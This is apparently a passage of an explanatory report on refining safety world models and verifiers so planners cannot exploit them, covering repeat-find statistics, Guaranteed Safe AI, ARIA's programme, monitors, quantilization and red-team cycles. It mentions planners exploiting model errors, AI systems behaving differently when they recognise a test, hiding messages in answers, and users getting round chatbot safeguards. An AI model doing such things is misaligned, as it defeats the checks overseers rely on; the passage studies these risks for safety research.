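A team that patches a model can estimate how close its current search is to running dry. One estimate uses repeated finds and takes its name from the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

chance that the next find is new ≈ (exploits seen exactly once) / (total finds).

Suppose engineers run 50 searches from different random starting points on the same model, and each ends in an exploit. One exploit appears 30 times, another 12 times and a third 5 times, while three others appear once each. The chance that the next search finds a new exploit is about 3/50, or 6 percent.

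The estimate works because the order of independent searches doesn't matter, so each of the 50 finds was equally likely to have come last. The last find is new only if its exploit appears nowhere else in the list, which is true of three of the 50.

An ordinary patching loop can't use this estimate, because it removes each exploit as soon as the planner finds it. Every exploit then appears only once, so the formula gives 100 percent however few remain. To use the estimate, the engineers have to let the planner find the same exploits repeatedly before patching them. They also can't tell from the 6 percent how many exploits are missing. There could be one that turns up in 6 percent of searches, or 600 that each turn up in one search out of 10,000.

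The answer also depends on what counts as the same exploit. Groß describes a V8 bug that the reporting system filed twice because the two crashes looked slightly different. If engineers counted such duplicates as separate bugs, they would overestimate the chance of finding something new. In Go, their estimate would be lower if they treated all cyclic attacks as one exploit than if they treated each kind of ring as a new one.

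The other estimate applies when tests find nothing. If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean tests, the failure rate is therefore below 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. The approximation is poor for very small *n*. For eight tests it gives 37.5 percent, while the exact limit is 31 percent.

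Like the guarantee for Angluin's random tests, this limit holds only for cases drawn in the same way as the tests. Suppose 3,000 randomly chosen plans reveal no exploit, which puts the share of exploits below 0.1 percent. If the true share were just under that limit, a planner that sampled 9,000 plans in the same way would find about nine exploits, and it would choose one if the model overrated it enough. To keep the chance of even one exploit among 9,000 plans below 5 percent, the engineers would need about 530,000 tests that reveal no exploit. Even then, a planner that concentrates its later samples around its best early ones, as CEM does, could find exploits more often than this calculation suggests.

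An upper limit on one attack's win rate may not hold for a new attack. After KataGo's developer patched it against the gift attack, that attack won none of 200 games, so its win rate was probably below 1.5 percent. The large-ring attack then won 75 percent of its games against the same version.

### Patches that create new faults

A patch can also add to the work. Anthropic's scanner supplied a proposed patch with each radare2 report. pancake writes that these patches often fixed the symptom instead of the cause, overlooked important design decisions, or left similar bugs in nearby code. Following up one report could uncover four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to roughly 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that needed a broader redesign.

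Most of those bugs were probably there before. To see what happens when patches create faults of their own, suppose a program starts with N faults and each patch fixes one but creates *q* new ones on average. The new faults need patches too, and these create more faults, so the expected total is

N + qN + q²N + … = N/(1 − q), if *q* is less than 1.

With 100 faults at the start, the loop needs about 111 patches to finish if *q* = 0.1, 200 if *q* = 0.5 and 1,000 if *q* = 0.9. The number rises sharply as *q* approaches 1. In the simulator that uses one friction coefficient for two floors, every patch removes one exploit and brings back another, so *q* is exactly 1 and the loop never ends.

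If a patch fixes *b* faults on average, the number of faults falls as long as *b* is greater than *q*. A broad patch can therefore have a few side effects and still reduce the total, although the side effects may be harder to spot because the patch changes more of the model. The round-trip check, for example, lowered success on some tasks where exploits had been rare.

To estimate *q*, engineers have to distinguish faults that a patch created from faults that it exposed. They can run each new exploit on the version before the patch, much as KataGo's developer did with the gift attack. If the exploit works there too, the fault is older than the patch. This check can miss an old fault that another exploit previously hid, as the loss of the ramps could have hidden box surfing. They then have to test the old fault directly, for example by putting a seeker on top of a box.

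## Refining a safety world model until a planner cannot break it

People would use a safety world model to decide whether an AI system may carry out a plan. An exploit in such a model is a harmful plan that the model rates as harmless. The best-known proposals for safety world models don't rely on the obvious way to remove exploits, which is to run the patching loop until a planner finds no more.

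### What the proposals ask for

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs with three parts. The world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, and the safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The AI system can remain a black box, because its outputs reach the world only if they pass the verifier.

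The paper grades verifiers from 0 to 10. Automated attacks on the system count as level 4 or 5, so a planner's failure to find an exploit would rank there too. A strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher, where the verifier at least measures how much it has not yet covered.

The paper's main text does not describe repeatedly attacking and patching the world model until the attacks fail. Supporters of the approach present it as an alternative to patching. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends the approach, describes current AI safety practice as finding examples of unsafe behaviour and patching them, and objects that nobody can test every input and situation. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before users got around its safeguards within a day.

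Under the proposal, human experts audit the world model, and regulators can challenge its assumptions. Once the system is running, a monitor compares the model's predictions with what happens. The paper gives no rule for when refinement may stop. Before the system can be used, the verifier's limit on the risk must meet a threshold that society sets, but the model may still contain errors at that point.

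The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a programme to build such systems, now worth £59 million. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI agent's actions against a mathematical model of the task. If the verifier finds a counterexample, a case in which the controller breaks the specification, that case becomes training data for the controller. In the terms of abstraction refinement, the plan treats every counterexample as a real bug. It takes the world model as the "ground truth", which is why Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit it.

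ARIA has since cancelled the programme's main machine-learning project because ordinary AI models were likely to gain the necessary skills anyway, as Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA then dropped a planned second phase on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. It gave the pace of AI progress as the reason, so these decisions are not evidence about whether a physical world model can be made accurate enough.

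Ammann's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, sets out the current plan, which runs until the end of 2027. If an attempted proof fails, the next search for a proof uses the counterexample. AI tools also show human reviewers edge cases and hidden assumptions, and teams update their models as they learn more. Ammann doesn't say when this updating ends, and doesn't use a planner's failure to break the model as the test of success.

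### What a proof leaves to the model

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for the probability that a policy proven safe in a world model is also safe in reality. Suppose the verifier proves that a policy is safe for *n* steps in the world model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy is then safe in reality over those steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

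| Chance of a model error per step | 10 steps | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0% | 36.8% | almost 0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10 million | 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.0% |

The proof can't supply ε, which has to come from evidence about the world. ε also has to hold for the steps the planner chooses, and in a maze, a planner may go directly to the one faulty wall.

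Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Someone who proves a system safe in a world model still has to show that the model matches the world, so the proof has "just moved [the problem] around a bit". Andrew Dickson gives an example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Engineers verified software for the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

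Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, in which case accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is incomplete because a planner needs accurate predictions only for the plan it carries out, while a safety model has to be right about every plan anyone might submit. The planner's knowledge may also be in a form that people can't audit.

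### Counterexamples too harmful to collect

In the earlier loops, a failed test did little damage. KataGo lost a game, or a robot dropped a cube. With a safety world model, the most important tests are too dangerous to run, so the loop can't collect the most important counterexamples. If the model wrongly predicts that a virus can't infect people, for example, a real trial would reveal the error by infecting someone.

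Engineers can use small trials, past accidents or a more detailed simulator instead. But they then have to predict the full plan's effects from this evidence, and that prediction is another world model with its own errors. Small trials also miss any error that appears only in large cases, as in Jha and Seshia's result on counterexamples below a fixed size.

Dalrymple avoids some of these problems by choosing tasks whose main processes scientists already understand and can measure, and where small differences at the start don't change the outcome much. Electricity grids and supply chains may qualify. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* excludes chatbots and problems that depend on what particular individuals do. These limits make the models easier to get right, but Dickson argues that the most serious AI threats all involve complex surroundings that include people.

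Tests in which no harm occurs can still limit the estimated rate of harm, but it takes many of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. This is weak evidence because a car with exactly that rate would pass the test 37 percent of the time. By the 3/*n* rule, a million clean miles rule out only rates above about three per million. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the estimate would no longer hold if human drivers became more aggressive around such cars.

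### When the deployed planner is stronger than the tester

OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, and people had examined it for decades. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the programme's call for proposals, reports that Claude Mythos Preview still found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it.

A safety world model would face the same problem whenever a better planner arrived. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple said the last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than expected. A team that tested its model against one year's best planner would have to rely on it against the next year's planners.

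The team could run each new planner against the model before using it. This would show which plans the planner prefers, but not which of them are exploits, because identifying exploits requires checking the model's predictions against what would really happen. The planner might also behave differently in tests. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that an AI system could recognize features found only in the test environment, as Ofria's organisms recognized familiar numbers.

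A tester can also share the planner's blind spots. In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues warn that systems which combine prediction with control or evaluation can fail at both at once, because the parts share data and internal representations. In the original gatekeeper plan, general AI models would help write the world model, search for proofs and provide the controller. A small, separate program can catch an invalid proof whoever wrote it, but it can't catch a false assumption in the world model. For this reason, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* opposes fully automated modelling and recommends that AI systems assist human experts instead.

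### Guaranteeing the worst case

One way to manage without a complete list of exploits is to use a model that allows for many possible worlds and have the verifier approve a plan only if it is safe in all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues call such a model a conservative over-approximation. It resembles the abstract models used in software verification, which include every behavior of the real program.

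For example, the engineers of the delivery robot on two floors kept switching its single friction coefficient between 0.3 and 0.6. Suppose the model instead allows every value in that range. At 2 metres per second, it predicts a slide of 34 to 68 cm, so the robot has to start braking at least 68 cm before the stairs. To slide a parcel the 60 cm needed to clear a fire door, the robot has to push it harder, at about 2.7 metres per second. The parcel will then slide between 62 and 124 cm, so the robot also has to make sure that the floor beyond the door is free. Both plans are safe without a patch, however hard the planner searches.

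Patching can end after a limited number of rounds if the engineers widen the range whenever the robot meets a floor outside it and never narrow it, so that no patch undoes another. Suppose the possible values run from 0.05 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and the range starts with 7 of those 20 values. Each patch adds at least one, so there can be at most 13 patches. This limit holds only if every floor can be described by a coefficient on this scale, and a sloping floor can't be.

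Each of the 13 surprises could also be an accident. On wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the robot would slide about 2 metres and go down the stairs before anyone widened the range. But with all 20 values in the range, the robot would have to start braking about 4 metres before the stairs. If the engineers also allowed for people who might do anything, perhaps no useful plan would pass.

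The verifier has to cover the whole range for the guarantee to hold against every planner. Dalrymple also considered using an adversary to search for the worst case, but a search with any time limit may miss it.

The critics and defenders disagree most clearly about biology. Dickson argues that to predict whether a virus is harmful, a computer would have to simulate a human body, with its estimated 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a much smaller calculation that checks every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't have to predict the course of a disease.

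This answers the objection about computing power, provided that scientists can predict each interaction well enough. But it doesn't cover every way a DNA sequence could do harm. Dickson mentions that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a sequence directly into a human cell, which requires no viral protein. The check replaces a list of dangerous viruses with a much shorter list of ways into a cell, but someone still has to make sure that the shorter list is complete.

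### Short horizons and narrow tasks

A model has fewer chances to be wrong over a short period, and the safe horizon quantifies this for planners in general. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. Dickson expects such guarantees to hold at best for short periods and only for rough approximations of the world.

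*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design called black-box simplex, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple, cautious one. It covers a long period of operation with a series of short checks.

1. Engineers work out from which states the cautious controller can bring the system back to safety. These are the recoverable states.
2. While the advanced controller runs, the verifier looks about two steps ahead.
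3. If the system would leave the recoverable states, the cautious controller takes over while it still can.

Every successful check leaves the system in a recoverable state from which the next check can start, so the checks can protect the system for as long as it runs. The planner can exploit the model's errors only within those two steps. But step 1 relies on a long-term prediction of what the cautious controller will do. This is easier than predicting every plan a strong planner might invent, though an error in that prediction would undermine all the later checks.

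Dividing a long run into short periods doesn't by itself reduce the total risk. If the model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of error at each step, then 1,000 periods of ten steps have the same 9.5 percent chance of at least one error as a single run of 10,000 steps. Short periods help if engineers use what they observe in one period to correct the model before the next.

Narrow tasks can also bound the patching loop. If a machine has only 20 settings, engineers can test every one, provided that conditions stay fixed and no setting is too dangerous to try. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other narrow targets, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That guarantee would be useful, but it would cover only those pathogens.

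### Limiting how hard the planner optimizes

Dalrymple and colleagues want safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to "relieve optimisation pressure". For example, searching for the lowest predicted risk would favour plans whose risk the model underestimates, so a planner could instead accept any plan with a predicted risk below 1 percent. However, the planner may still search for the cheapest or fastest plan that meets this limit, and that search will favour a fast but dangerous plan if an exploit makes it look safe.

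Quantilization limits the whole search. The planner draws plans from a trusted source, such as a program that imitates human operators, and picks one at random from the best-rated fraction *q*. If a fraction *p* of the source's plans are harmful, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most *p*/*q*, because even if all the harmful plans are in the top group, they make up no more than *p*/*q* of it. With *p* at one in a million and *q* at 1 percent, the limit is one in 10,000.

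This limit holds however wrong the world model is, and it needs no patches. But it requires good evidence that *p* is small, which is hard to get for rare disasters. It also applies to each decision separately, so 10,000 decisions could still include one harmful plan on average. A planner that picks at random from the top 1 percent also usually misses the best plans, which puts its users at a disadvantage against anyone who searches without restraint.

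*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a stricter limit, intended to stop an AI system from hiding messages or dangerous effects in its answers. The verifier would also check that a solution is the only one that meets the requirements, so the system could only give that answer or decline. It could not pick whichever of several approved plans best exploits the model. But most practical tasks have many acceptable solutions, so the post also allows a looser version that limits how much choice the system has.

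### Monitoring with a fallback

When a run-time monitor detects that events have diverged from the model's predictions, a backup controller takes over. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching a system off can be dangerous, for example in a moving car, so the backup must be able to bring the system to a safe state. The warning scores that failed on the Wall task were computed from predicted states, which the planner had already selected to look normal. A monitor uses real observations, so it can detect errors that nobody listed in advance.

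The monitor has to detect the model's errors early enough for the robot to stop safely. Suppose the delivery robot starts braking 68 cm before the stairs on wet tiles with a friction coefficient of 0.1. After 10 cm, the model predicts a speed of at most 1.85 metres per second, but the robot is still moving at 1.95. The monitor detects the difference, but the robot needs another 1.9 metres to stop and has only 58 cm left. The engineers could avoid this by having the robot test its brakes further from the stairs.

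A monitor that intervenes in time turns a harmful counterexample into a near miss, which engineers can use to patch the model. The patching may still go on forever if the model can't represent the real system accurately, but the counterexamples no longer cause accidents. This assumes that errors can be detected before they cause harm, that the backup works in every state where it might have to take over, and that nobody has tampered with the sensors. Wang and colleagues list attacks on world models at every stage of their use, including attacks on the observations they receive and the updates engineers make afterwards, so an attacker might be able to corrupt the patches themselves.

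### Systems that people have built and attacked

The best evidence so far comes from software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, attackers tried to break into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter, that were protected by formally verified software. According to Ammann, the verified components withstood sustained attacks. One of these components was seL4, the core of an operating system, whose 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years to verify.

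Software is a favourable case because engineers can replay a counterexample on the real program. But Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some verified systems by interfering with the hardware. The proofs about those programs relied on false assumptions about the machines running them.

ARIA is now funding eight projects, with £22 million in total, to find out whether AI can make such verification practical on a larger scale. ARIA's call for proposals, which aims to remove whole classes of exploits instead of patching them one at a time, sets out a cycle of eight weeks:

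1. A team spends six weeks building a piece of software and proving that it meets a stated specification.
2. An independent red team, which has been able to watch the work, spends a week trying to break it.
3. The builders spend a week studying the results and choosing their next target.

There is time for about eight cycles between September 2026 and the end of November 2027. The builders move on to a new target after each cycle, so the loop ends on schedule, whether or not the red team could still break the software. ARIA includes the red team because the specification may be incomplete, the builders may have overlooked a route of attack, and their assumptions may fail in use. The cycles exclude social engineering, misconfigured systems and physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the purely digital attacks they cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks.

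These tests will show how often a determined attacker finds something that a proof left out, but they won't test a model of the physical world. An earlier project described by ARIA comes closer to that. Its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the process, and began testing its tools with companies. ARIA's account doesn't mention anyone attacking the models. Researchers could usefully let a strong planner search the models for plans that pass every safety check, then try the best ones on a small scale with spare stock, where a failure would delay a delivery without leaving a patient short of medicine.
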